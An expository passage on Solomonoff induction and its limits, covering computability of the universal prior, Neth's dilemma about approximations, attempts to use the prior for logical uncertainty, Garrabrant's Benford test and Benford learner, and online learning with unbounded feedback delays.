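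A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both totals rise as you compute, but the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter prove that the predictions are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right probability, but that no program can produce lower bounds that rise towards it. You can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but you don't know whether it has run long enough for that guess to be accurate.

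Sterkenburg has a short proof that rising lower bounds on the predictions are impossible:

- Suppose that a program could produce them. An endless run of 1s is a computable sequence, so after enough 1s the predictor must give another 1 a probability above 1/2.
- Compute lower bounds for longer and longer runs in parallel until one of the bounds exceeds 1/2. The true probability of a 1 at that point is then above 1/2 as well. Put a 0 there instead.
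- Continue with 1s. The bits so far followed by endless 1s are again a computable sequence, so you will find another point at which a 1 has a probability above 1/2. Put a 0 there too, and go on in the same way.
- A program can carry out this procedure, so the resulting sequence is computable and the predictor's total loss on it should be finite. But each inserted 0 costs more than 1 bit, and there are infinitely many of them.

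The proof doesn't work for guesses that merely converge, because a guess above 1/2 might later drop below it. The 0 you inserted there would then no longer contradict the prediction.

Leike and Hutter show that removing all the programs that eventually stop printing makes the universal prior harder to compute. For some universal machines, the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. To decide whether a program belongs in it, you would have to know whether the program keeps printing forever, which you can't find out just by running it for longer.

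### What happens when you have to predict now

In the example of the three programs with weights 8, 2 and 1, suppose you have to predict before the heaviest has printed its next bit. The other two have both printed 0. If you leave out the unfinished program and renormalise, the probability of a 1 is 0/3 = 0. The ideal probability is 8/11, because the unfinished program would print 1. If a 1 appears, your loss is infinite and both of the programs you relied on are refuted.

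The heavy program's lack of output is ambiguous, so you can't simply blame this result on leaving the program out. If the program is slow and will eventually print 1, the ideal probability of a 1 is 8/11. If it has stopped printing for good, that probability is 0 after normalisation. No algorithm can distinguish the two situations in every case. You have established only that at least 3/11 of the weight is on 0. The other 8/11 could still go to 1, to 0 or to neither.

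Computing for longer can also make your prediction worse. Suppose you use 1/2 until a program prints its bit. Once the lighter programs have printed theirs, your probability for a 1 drops from 1/2 to 0, which is further from 8/11. It becomes correct only when the heaviest program prints its bit, and you cannot tell from the earlier guesses that this will happen.

Allowing more steps doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the program with the most weight needs 2^n steps to print bit n, and you can run it for n³ steps at stage n. For simplicity, assume it computes each bit separately.

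| Stage n | Steps needed for bit n | Budget in steps | Last bit you can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 729 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1,000,000 | 19 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 1,000,000,000 | 29 |

From the tenth bit on, the program's answer is always late. The delay also limits how much old data you can use to test the program. By stage 1,000, you have seen about 1,000 bits but can check the program against only about the first 30. If another equally slow program gives the same 30 bits and differs afterwards, you can't tell which of them fits the data, although the ideal predictor would have eliminated one of them long ago. Even with a budget of n^10 steps, you can check only the first 99 bits by stage 1,000.

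Some researchers respond by building time limits into the mixture, and others use speed priors, which penalize programs for running time as well as length. Any such method still needs a rule for when to stop computing and make a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if the rule is computable, the whole method is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the rule isn't computable, nobody can follow it, and the universal prior is no longer effectively within reach.

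### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine. On a perversely designed machine, the program for "ten 0s and then 1s forever" can be shorter than the program for "0s forever", so that after ten 0s the predictor expects a 1. Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that such differences disappear as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by saying that people can use computable approximations. In a 2023 paper that Sterkenburg discusses, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that they can't give both replies.

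On its own, the reply about data is largely correct. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run the other's programs, then the first machine's prior gives every string at least 2^−c times the probability that the second machine's prior gives it. A translator in the other direction gives a similar bound, so each prior dominates the other. When a computable process generates the data, both priors converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other, with probability 1. However, Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. The theorem also guarantees little in the short run, because c can be arbitrarily large.

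Computable approximations don't have this property. Each one fails on the sequence that Putnam's procedure builds against it, and different approximations can fail on different sequences. For example, suppose Putnam's procedure builds a sequence against an approximation A that has a small time budget. Some program prints this sequence, and another approximation B can have a large enough time budget to give that program positive weight. On this sequence, B's probability for the correct next bit converges to 1, by the same argument as for the universal prior, while A's never rises above 1/2. Their predictions therefore never converge, even though A and B receive the same data.

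So a defender who recommends approximations can't dismiss the choice of machine or time budget by saying that its effects will disappear as data accumulate. The convergence theorem requires the uncomputable prior. Convergence would also be secure if all acceptable approximations had to agree about which sequences are possible, but this would bring back the kind of assumption that the universal prior was meant to avoid. Every computable predictor effectively rules out some computable sequence, so the approximations would all have to rule out the same ones in advance.

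Another possible reply is that the universal prior represents your real degrees of belief, and the approximations are only tools for calculating them. The disagreement between A and B would then be a difference between two such tools. But if everything a person says and does follows from a computable process in their head, it is hard to see what would make it true that they have an uncomputable prior, or that they have one such prior rather than another.

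### Is the ideal still a useful guide?

Solomonoff knew that his prior was uncomputable, and he wrote in 1997 that it could still serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosophical project of looking for norms of rationality that people can try to approach but can't satisfy. The usual way to approximate the universal prior is to limit the number of computation steps and then raise the limit. As the limit goes to infinity, you recover the original definition, so in that sense larger limits give better approximations. Some researchers find this a helpful picture of machine learning, in which methods improve as their resources grow.

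Sterkenburg doubts that we explain a method's success by calling it an approximation of the universal prior. He argues that any computable predictor is such an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit, because you can design the machine so that the predictor is the only hypothesis it can run within the limit. Even a rule that always assigns probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1 would qualify. If every possible method is an approximation of the ideal, we learn nothing about a successful method by calling it one.

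Fixing the machine in advance can avoid this objection, since most predictors will then not count as approximations at a given limit. But the choice of machine has to be justified, and the loss bound doesn't help because it holds for all universal machines. Sterkenburg thinks the justification would closely resemble an argument for particular assumptions about the data. He would rather have researchers examine those assumptions directly, since every computable learning method has some.

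Sterkenburg also questions whether the theory supports the preference for short programs, which people often consider its main lesson. The proof of the loss bound uses dominance, which any positive weight guarantees. Halving a program's weight raises its bound by one bit. He also sees little reason to use semimeasures if the method no longer has to be computable. An average over all the computable probability measures also converges on every computable sequence, and its probabilities add up to 1.

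The "gold standard" defence is most convincing as a claim about the limit. It is useful to know that a predictor with unlimited computation could learn any computable pattern with a loss of l bits, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can match this. But two approximations with the same limit can make very different predictions in the short term, and Sterkenburg finds nothing in the theory to determine which is better. In the three-program example, you need to estimate, while the heaviest program is still running, how likely it is to print a 1. The definition of M uses only the program's finished output, so approximating M more closely means running the program for longer, which doesn't help if you have to predict now.

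## Can the universal prior learn which mathematical sentences are true?

The universal prior learns any computable sequence of bits, and mathematics is full of computable patterns. So you might try writing mathematics as a sequence of bits, conditioning the prior on the theorems proved so far, and using its predictions as probabilities for the sentences still unsettled.

### Turning theorems into bits

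You can number the sentences of arithmetic 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each is a finite string of symbols. Let bit N be 1 if Peano arithmetic proves sentence N, and 0 if it proves the negation. A belief about sentence N is then a belief about bit N.

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, calls this the obvious approach and sees two problems with it. First, the universal prior does not treat the bits as sentences. If sentence 41 is the negation of sentence 40, and you condition on bit 40 being 1, bit 41 still has some probability of being 1. Second, the programs in the universal prior print their bits from left to right, but a program that searches for proofs does not find them in that order. If it waits until it can print bit 40, it may wait forever, because some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. Demski instead defined a prior over logical theories.

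In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2018) doubted that these problems were real. The universal prior is a distribution over whole sequences, so you can condition it on the seventh bit being 1 without specifying the first six. He proposed going through all proofs in Peano arithmetic in order of length, conditioning on bit N being 1 when sentence N is proved and on bit N being 0 when it is refuted. Every update also changes the probabilities of the other bits.

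Each theorem ends up with probability 1, since the search eventually reaches its proof. But cousin_it expected the probabilities to converge much sooner, "far outpacing our slow proof search". He argued that the universal prior learns every computable regularity, including relations between bits such as "if A is provable and 'A implies B' is provable, then B is provable". After enough examples, it would apply these relations to sentences that the search hadn't reached.

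### Which patterns the universal prior provably learns

In the comments, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked which theorem he was relying on. The nearest one she knew of was in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). The paper considers sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The even bits are easy to learn to predict, but the usual loss bound doesn't help here, because the odd bits may follow no computable rule, and then no program prints the whole sequence.

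Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised universal prior also learns to predict the bits of a sequence that a computable rule predicts correctly. The rule must predict each of these bits from the bits before it, make no prediction about the others, and always be right when it predicts. If it predicts infinitely often, the probability that the prior gives to the correct bit at those positions converges to 1.

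The proof uses the programs that fit the data so far but are about to break the rule. Because the rule is computable, you can detect the first violation in a program's output and cut it off there. This turns rule-breaking programs into programs that print one finite string and halt. The share of the weight held by such programs shrinks to zero as the string gets longer. Without normalisation, the result fails even for repeated bits. There is a sequence on which the probability of the correct even-numbered bit keeps falling short of 1 by a fixed amount, because programs that stop printing hold too much of the weight.

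Kosoy pointed out that the theorem covers a bit only when the predictor has already seen all the bits before it. Suppose that bits 1,000 and 5,000 are equal by some computable rule, and the predictor has seen neither. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it gives them the same probability now. In arithmetic, these bits could represent two unproved sentences that are easily shown to be equivalent, and a good reasoner should give them the same probability before anyone settles either one. cousin_it agreed that he had no proof and retracted the post. The prior might still learn such relations, but nobody had shown that it does.

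The theorem also requires the program that computes the rule to finish at every point in the sequence, even if only to decline to predict. In arithmetic, this excludes the rule "search for a proof of sentence N, and predict 1 if you find one", because the search never ends if there is no proof. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules like this, but leave the question open. Sentences about the digits of pi don't raise this problem, because a program can settle every one of them.

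The gap that Kosoy identified exists only for data without a computable source. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the universal prior "merges strongly" with every computable probability measure. If the measure generates the data, then with probability 1 the prior and the measure come to agree about all future events, however remote, including relations between unseen bits.

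### Later results

The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished theorem, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it. Their own proof does not need that theorem, and it also shows how fast the errors shrink, which the 2011 paper had left open. For a fixed pattern, the sum of the squared errors is finite, although their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. The sum of the errors themselves can grow without limit, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, even though the squares of these numbers add up to only about 1.64.

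A predictor can get ever better at predicting the instances of a general law without assigning the law itself a high probability. Suppose it gives the wrong value of each successive even bit a probability of 1/100, then 1/101, then 1/102, and so on. It then gives each correct value a probability of at least 99%. But the probability it gives to all the bits following the pattern is 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × …, which shrinks to zero as more bits are included.

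Bauwens and Kuznetsov give a better bound for classification, in which the predictor sees an arbitrary input, guesses its label and is then told the answer. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the total squared error grows only slightly faster than k³. The inputs could be sentences and the labels "proved" or "refuted", as long as a program can settle the sentences within the limit. This would avoid the problem of order, but it would still guarantee nothing about two sentences whose labels are both unknown.

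*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gets further with a different predictor. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a randomised program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle. In borderline cases it may answer at random, which avoids contradictions like the one Putnam used against computable predictors. Both the programs in the mixture and the predictor built from them can consult the oracle.

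One hypothesis in this mixture copies the predictor's own probabilities on the odd bits and follows the repetition rule on the even bits. If this hypothesis has weight 2^−k, the predictor's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's total loss by at most k bits. The two have the same loss on the odd bits, and the hypothesis has no loss on the even bits, so the predictor loses at most k bits on all the even bits together. The argument doesn't work for the ordinary universal prior, because a program can't compute the prior's predictions well enough for a hypothesis in the mixture to copy them.

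Kusum also covers rules that give probabilities, such as "this bit is 1 with probability 0.7", and rules about the next m bits jointly, for any fixed m. The joint rules cover some relations between unseen bits, but only nearby ones, and a sentence and its consequences can be any distance apart in the numbering. For the ordinary universal prior, even the question about probabilistic rules is still open.

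### A true hypothesis that never wins

After Kosoy's question, cousin_it realised that he had assumed something false about Bayesian reasoning in general. He had thought that if a hypothesis has positive prior probability and the data always agree with it, its probability must rise to 1. His counterexample is a prior that gives weight 1/2 to each of two hypotheses:

- A: all even bits are 0, and the odd bits are fair coin flips.
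- B: all odd bits are 0, and the even bits are fair coin flips.

The statement "all even bits are 0" starts with probability 1/2. All of that comes from A, because under B the statement requires infinitely many coin flips to come up 0, which has probability 0. If every observed bit is 0, each 0 in an odd position is evidence for B, which gave it probability 1, and each 0 in an even position is equally strong evidence for A.

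| Zeros seen | Probability of "all even bits are 0" | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The numbers alternate like this forever. After a million zeros, the reasoner still gives the next even-numbered bit only a 2/3 probability of being 0. This is consistent with theorems about Bayesian convergence, which hold "with probability 1" under the prior and so can fail on sequences with prior probability 0. This prior gives 2n zeros in a row a probability of 2^−n, so an endless run of zeros has probability 0.

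The example refutes cousin_it's original argument, because a prior can give a true regularity positive probability and still not learn it. It doesn't prove that the universal prior fails. The universal prior includes a short program that prints zeros forever, so it quickly learns this sequence. cousin_it said he would be surprised if a similar example existed for the universal prior and computable hypotheses, though he couldn't rule it out.

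### Earning trust on hard bits and spending it on easy ones

Scott Garrabrant, first author of the 2016 paper on logical induction, replied with a more general argument. Suppose that all even bits are 1 and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Suppose also that the mixture includes a hypothesis H that somehow predicts every odd bit correctly. H can gain weight on the odd bits and then give a 90% probability to the next even bit being 0. It loses weight when that bit turns out to be 1, but it can regain the weight on later odd bits and make the same wrong prediction again.

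For example, suppose H competes with a hypothesis G that is certain of every even bit and treats the odd bits as coin flips. They start with equal weights, and H makes its false prediction on every fourth even bit. Each odd bit doubles H's weight relative to G's, so the ratio is 16 to 1 before the first false prediction. The mixture then gives the correct bit a probability of (16 × 0.1 + 1 × 1)/17, or about 0.15. The mistake divides the ratio by 10, to 1.6 to 1, which is still above its starting value. Four odd bits later the ratio is 25.6 to 1, and the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of only 0.13. This probability gets closer to 0.1 with each false prediction, although G has predicted every even bit perfectly.

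The mixture is doing what Bayes' rule requires. In each round, H loses about 3.3 bits on its one bad prediction and G loses 4 bits on the coin flips, so H has the better total score. A Bayesian mixture updates each hypothesis's weight according to its total score, so it cannot favor G on even bits and H on odd ones.

H is uncomputable, so it isn't in the universal prior, and the example doesn't show that the universal prior makes this mistake. Garrabrant concluded that if Solomonoff induction handles such patterns correctly, it does so because of which hypotheses are in the mixture, not how it combines them. Kusum's later proof supports this conclusion, since it depends on the mixture containing a hypothesis that copies the predictor on the odd bits. According to Garrabrant, you can add uncomputable hypotheses to a logical inductor without losing the good predictions on the even bits.

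cousin_it objected that this was a complaint against Bayes, not just against Solomonoff, and that any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. Garrabrant accepted the description but limited it to cases where the prior gives the real world probability 0. If the true hypothesis has positive weight, the loss bound ensures that nothing can keep misleading the mixture in this way.

For arithmetic, the truth lies outside the universal prior. A consistent completion of Peano arithmetic marks every sentence true or false without contradicting the axioms or itself. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) cites a theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare that the set of these completions is "negligible", meaning a program with access to coin flips has probability 0 of printing one. The universal prior therefore gives the whole set probability 0. So Garrabrant's exception is the normal case for the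 bit encoding, and the usual Bayesian guarantees don't apply. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that a logical inductor's limiting probabilities, by contrast, give the set of completions positive probability.

### Programs that search for proofs and then toss coins

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a different objection, which would apply even if the prior learned every pattern. A short program could search all proofs up to length 10^100, printing 1 for each sentence it proves and 0 for each sentence it refutes, and tossing a coin for the rest. Every bit you condition on comes from a proof you have found, and your proofs are much shorter than 10^100, so the program gets all of these bits right. Dai couldn't think of comparably short programs that would do as well, apart from variations with other limits, so he expected programs of this type to end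 up with almost all the weight.

In a sense, this would prove cousin_it right. The ideal predictor would be nearly certain of every theorem with a proof shorter than 10^100, long before you found the proof. But that certainty would come from its logical omniscience, and you would have to run the proof search yourself to approximate the predictor.

The search program's probabilities are poor for sentences beyond its limit. If it can't settle a remote digit of pi, it gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the ten sentences from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9". A program that gives each one 1/10 would be much more useful to someone who has to bet now. But that program loses about 0.47 bits on average for each such sentence you settle, while the search program loses nothing. After 1,000 of them, its weight relative to the search program has fallen by a factor of about 2^470. The data also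 can't correct the coin tosses, because you condition only on sentences you have settled, and the search program settles all of those without tossing a coin.

Dai's argument is informal, and he didn't prove that no other kind of short program could compete. He also considered conditioning the prior on a human mathematician's probability estimates instead of on proofs, but thought this might only pick out that human from all the programs. cousin_it accepted that slow programs would probably get most of the weight. He was more interested in whether sequence prediction could handle logical uncertainty at all. If it could, he would try a prior that favours fast programs.

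## What goes wrong when hypotheses get a time limit and answers arrive late?

A predictor with a deadline can't wait for every program to finish. A natural way to adapt Solomonoff induction is to compute as many correct answers as time allows, find a program that quickly gives all of them, and use it for the next question. Garrabrant (2015) tried this in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts. Contrary to his expectation, the method can give wrong probabilities even in a simple case, because it favours programs that stay consistent with their earlier guesses, which were made with less computing time.

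### The Benford test

To test such a method, you need infinitely many questions whose right probability is clear even though nobody can compute the answers. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out in its introduction that doing well on one sentence in the long run means little, since a search for proofs is enough for that. Garrabrant therefore makes the questions harder as the machine gets more time, and asks whether its probabilities converge to the right value along the whole sequence.

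The questions come from Benford's law, under which the first digit of a naturally occurring number is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. Six of the first 20, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with 1.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, consider extremely large powers of 3, written with arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably no one will ever know its first digit. If you have to give a quick probability that this digit is a 1, the reasonable answer is log₁₀(2), about 0.301. A method passes the Benford test if the probabilities it gives that these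 powers begin with 1 converge to log₁₀(2) as the number of arrows grows, and it computes each probability within a set time limit.

You could pass the Benford test by writing 0.301 into the program, so the test is only interesting for methods that learn the number from easier sentences. In a weak version, the method can be designed on the assumption that it will be tested only on the Benford sentences. In the full version, these sentences are scattered among all the sentences of set theory, and the method has to identify them as a group.

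### Irreducible patterns

The answer 0.301 is right only if no quick calculation gives a better one. Garrabrant's first version of the test used the Ackermann numbers, another very fast-growing sequence, and failed this condition for some sentences. Whenever n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is also a power of 10 and so begins with a 1, which means a good reasoner would give those sentences probability 1. He switched to powers of 3 so that 0.301 would be reasonable every time.

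Garrabrant and his colleagues state the condition in general form. Take an infinite set of sentences, each of which can be proved or refuted, and suppose that a program can quickly recognise the members of the set. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if no quick program can pick out a subset in which the proportion of true sentences settles anywhere other than p. More exactly, there must be a constant c such that for every program W that selects sentences from the set within the time limit, and every m from 3 up to the number W selects,

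|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

Here r is the proportion of the first m sentences selected by W that are provable, and K(W) is the length of W in bits. For example, if c is 1 and W is 10 bits long, r can differ from p by up to 0.15 after 10,000 sentences but only by about 0.016 after a million.

The right-hand side shrinks at the same rate as a real coin's frequencies converge. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will find a streak by chance. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in a preprint with almost the same title, prove that if coin tosses decided which sentences were provable, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

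This definition helps determine which sentences to compare a given sentence with. For example, "N is prime", for all large N, is not an irreducible pattern, because a quick program can select the even numbers, none of which are prime. When no quick program can find a subset with a different frequency of true sentences, a reasoner with limited time has no further pattern to find.

Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern, so the test depends on the assumption that they do. Garrabrant and colleagues also assume that these powers of 3 follow Benford's law. They think this is probably true but not very important, because any other sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys the law could replace the powers of 3.

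### The Solomonoff-inspired algorithm

Garrabrant's first attempt at the test assumes a program E that slowly prints the correct answers, each a 0 or a 1. To answer question N, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run E for as long as the time limit allows. Suppose it has printed the first n answers, where n is usually much smaller than N.
2. Sample a machine at random, with short machines much more likely than long ones. The machine may toss coins. Sample a time limit for it as well, with generous limits less likely than tight ones.
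3. Compare the machine's answers with the n known ones. If it gets any of them wrong, discard it and go back to step 2. A machine that runs out of time on a question has its answer replaced by a coin toss.
4. Give the surviving machine's answer to question N.

The algorithm keeps the same machine for later questions until E prints another answer, then samples again. The algorithm's probability for an answer of 1 is the chance that this procedure outputs a 1. It uses each machine with probability proportional to the machine's initial weight times its probability of getting all the known answers right, so the sampling carries out Bayes' rule.

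Garrabrant explains why this looked promising. A machine that gives poor probabilities for the Benford sentences can be modified to answer 1 to each of them with probability 0.301, leaving its other answers unchanged. If the original machine used a fair coin for the Benford sentences, the modified one gains about 0.12 bits per sentence on average. After 1,000 of them, it is typically about 2^117 times as likely to have answered them all correctly, which easily makes up for its somewhat longer program. Garrabrant says that the algorithm passes the weak Benford test, though he did not publish the proof.

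This argument is incomplete because the machines also have to get all the other answers right. A machine can improve its chances by making its answer to one question depend on its answer to another, including one it answered much earlier with much less time.

### How 1/3 becomes 4/9 or 5/9

Garrabrant gave a concrete example in July 2015. Let f be a function whose values are 0 or 1. You can compute f(n) in 2^n steps, but no program with less time can predict it consistently better than a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. The questions alternate between two kinds:

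- Question 2k asks for f(2k).
- Question 2k + 1 asks whether f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) are different. The answer is 1 if they are and 0 if they are equal.

A machine has about N² steps to answer question N. With k = 3, question 7 is whether f(7) and f(1000) differ, and question 1000 is what f(1000) equals.

At question 7 the machine has 49 steps, too few for f(7), which takes 128. Both values are therefore like tosses of the 1/3 coin, and the probability that exactly one of them is 1 is

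1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

At question 1000 the machine has a million steps. It cannot compute f(1000), which takes about 10^301 steps, so the correct probability of a 1 is 1/3. But it can now easily compute f(7) and look up its answer to question 7.

Suppose f(7) is 0. Then f(7) and f(1000) differ exactly when f(1000) is 1, so questions 7 and 1000 have the same answer. A machine that answers them differently must get one wrong, and the algorithm will discard it once E has printed both answers. The machine therefore does best to repeat its answer to question 7, which was 1 with probability 4/9, so it answers 1 to question 1000 with probability 4/9. If f(7) is 1, the two questions have opposite answers, so the machine does best to reverse its earlier answer, and it answers 1 with probability 1 − 4/9 = 5/9.

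A machine that gives the correct probability of 1/3 loses weight relative to the repeating machine. Both are equally likely to be right about question 7, but if the repeating machine is right there, it is also right about question 1000. The correct machine guesses again on question 1000 and is right with probability 1/3 if f(1000) is 1 and 2/3 if it is 0. Each such pair of questions therefore multiplies the repeating machine's relative weight by 3 or 1.5, which comes to a factor of at least 3,300 after 20 pairs.

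The errors don't cancel out either. Since f(7) and its counterparts are 0 two thirds of the time, the average probability is 2/3 × 4/9 + 1/3 × 5/9 = 13/27, or about 0.48. (The post sets the overall time limit at N³ steps, which by the algorithm's own rule would leave no time for running E, but a limit such as N⁴ avoids this without changing the argument.)

Learning that f(7) is 0 should change your probability for question 7 from 4/9 to 1/3 and leave your probability for question 1000 unchanged. But the machine has already answered question 7, so it can only adjust its answer to question 1000.

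The same thing can happen with the Benford sentences. Consider the sentence "the first digit of A is a 1 if and only if the first digit of B is a 1", where A and B are two of the huge numbers and B is far larger. If you know neither digit, the sentence has a probability of 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. A machine that later computes A's first digit and finds a 1 is then pushed toward answering "yes" for B with probability 0.58 instead of 0.301. In the comments to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Abram Demski pointed out that machines might avoid the conflict by answering the combined sentence with a probability other than 0.58. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that a wrong probability for the combined sentences would be just as bad.

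His argument covered only restricted lists of questions like the ones above, and he had no proof that the algorithm fails when the questions include every sentence of set theory. He suspected more broadly that any method fails the Benford test if it scores machines by how many answers they get right and samples them by score and simplicity.

### Guessing everything again with the same amount of time

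The problem comes from combining a guess made with 49 steps and one made with a million. Garrabrant's first fix, iterated resource-bounded Solomonoff induction, discards all earlier guesses whenever a new question arrives. It came out of conversations with Benja Fallenstein in August 2015.

To answer question n, the algorithm runs E for n steps to get some known answers. Then, for each question from 1 to n in order, it samples machines until one predicts every known answer from the answers before it. That machine gets 2^n steps to extend the list of guesses made so far in this run. The algorithm returns the last guess and starts question n + 1 with an empty list. The running time is proportional to n × 2^n if E is slow enough.

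In the example, suppose the time limit is long enough to compute f(7) but not f(1000). The machine that guesses question 7 in the new run already has the value of f(7). If f(7) is 0, it should answer 1 to question 7 with probability 1/3, and repeating that answer for question 1000 gives 1 with probability 1/3. If f(7) is 1, it should answer 1 to question 7 with probability 2/3, and reversing that answer for question 1000 also gives 1 with probability 1/3. So the algorithm can keep its guesses consistent without distorting the later ones.

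This example shows how the repair is meant to work, but it assumes that the sampled machines have learned the right probabilities. Garrabrant had no positive results about the algorithm and only suspected that it gets simple cases like this one right.

### The Benford learner

The second repair is the Benford learner, which Garrabrant published in August 2015. Rather than rely on machines that answer every question, it looks for a class of sentences similar to the one in question and uses the frequency of true ones as that sentence's probability.

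Suppose the learner needs a probability for sentence N. It considers every candidate value P among 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also considers all programs shorter than log N bits that quickly accept sentence N, and each of these defines a class of sentences to which N belongs. A program X proposes a class, and a program Y challenges it by picking out part of the class. The learner counts the sentences that both programs accept, in order, until it reaches one that it can't prove or refute in time. If it has counted Q sentences and a fraction F of them are true, the score is the larger of two numbers:

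K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q))

Lower scores are better. The first number is higher for more complicated classes, and the second is higher when P is further from the observed frequency. Suppose the frequency is 0.3, P is 0.5 and Y is 10 bits long. The second number is 1.3 after 10,000 sentences, 12 after a million and about 117 after 100 million. For each P and each challenger Y, the learner takes the X with the lowest score. It then chooses the P for which the highest of these scores, across all challengers, is lowest.

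The proof that this works has two parts. Let Z be the program that recognises an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let N be a sentence in that pattern.

- If P is close to p, then X = Z gives a score that stays below a fixed bound for every challenger, because no quick program can find a part of the pattern with a different frequency.
- If P stays away from p by some fixed amount, then Y = Z is a challenger that eventually pushes the score above any bound. A complicated X has a high score anyway. A simple X shares more and more settled sentences with Z as N grows, and their frequency approaches p, so the second number keeps growing.

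For large enough N, the learner must therefore choose a P close to p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern. If the Benford sentences form one, the learner passes the Benford test without being given Benford's law.

Garrabrant's function f doesn't cause trouble here, because the learner has no old answers to preserve. A quick program can divide questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on into two groups, according to whether f(3), f(5), f(7) and so on are 0 or 1. The division makes no difference, because f(10^k) is 1 in about a third of the cases in each group.

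If the learner may spend T(N) steps on each program it runs, its total running time is at most proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). The N⁴ factor comes from trying about N values of P, up to N programs for each of X and Y, and up to N sentences in each class. The learner is far too slow to use, because considering programs of 100 bits requires an N of about 2^100, which makes N⁴ about 10^120.

The learner also does little for sentences outside irreducible patterns. It converges to 1 on any provable sentence in the roundabout sense that repeatedly adding pairs of "not" in front of the sentence gives an irreducible pattern with probability 1. For a sentence that can't be proved or refuted, it is unclear whether the probabilities converge. An undecidable sentence can also stop the count for an otherwise useful class. *Benford Test with Gaps* considers the goal of assigning the right probabilities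 to patterns with undecidable sentences mixed in, but it offers no algorithm that achieves this and proves that a similar but stronger property is impossible.

Vanessa Kosoy has shown that predictors other than the Benford learner can pass a Benford test. In *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*, she restates irreducible patterns in terms of complexity theory, allowing the selecting programs to toss coins. She then proves that a family of predictors she had already been studying passes the corresponding test.

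### Why late answers make good forecasters look bad

In Garrabrant's example, the answer to question 7 isn't known until someone has computed f(1000), long after question 1000 comes up. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction Three Difficulty Settings*, a follow-up to his series, distinguishes this case from an easier one in which every answer arrives before the next question. According to the post, one of the most valuable properties of a predictor is achievable in the easier case but provably impossible when answers can be arbitrarily late.

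Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study such delays using forecasters, which make predictions from the answers revealed so far. A forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in a given collection. When feedback is prompt, researchers usually want the average regret per prediction to go to zero. Earlier work on delayed feedback mostly assumed an upper limit on the delay, but the delay has to keep growing if you use small computations to learn to predict ever larger ones.

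Their example uses fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they learn how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The loss is the squared error, so a forecaster who gives heads probability p loses (1 − p)² on heads and p² on tails. The best forecast is always 1/2, which loses 1/4 each time. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails.

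Suppose the first three coins land tails and the next three land heads, tails and heads.

| Coins so far | Latest result | Predictions so far | Total loss of "always 1/2" | Total loss of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | tails | 111 | 28 | 111 |
| 4 | heads | 1,111 | 278 | 111 |
| 5 | tails | 11,111 | 2,778 | 10,111 |
| 6 | heads | 111,111 | 27,778 | 10,111 |

The gambler takes the lead whenever a coin after the first lands heads, because the latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions so far. The best possible forecaster's average regret is then at least 0.15, no matter how many coins have been flipped.

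If we add a second gambler who is always certain of tails, then after each coin one of the two has a very low total loss. A forecaster can only keep up with that gambler by giving more than half its probability to the correct side of every coin, and with fair coins it will fail infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no forecaster's average regret can go to zero here. The problem is with using average regret as the standard, since a forecaster that always answers 1/2 makes no avoidable mistakes.

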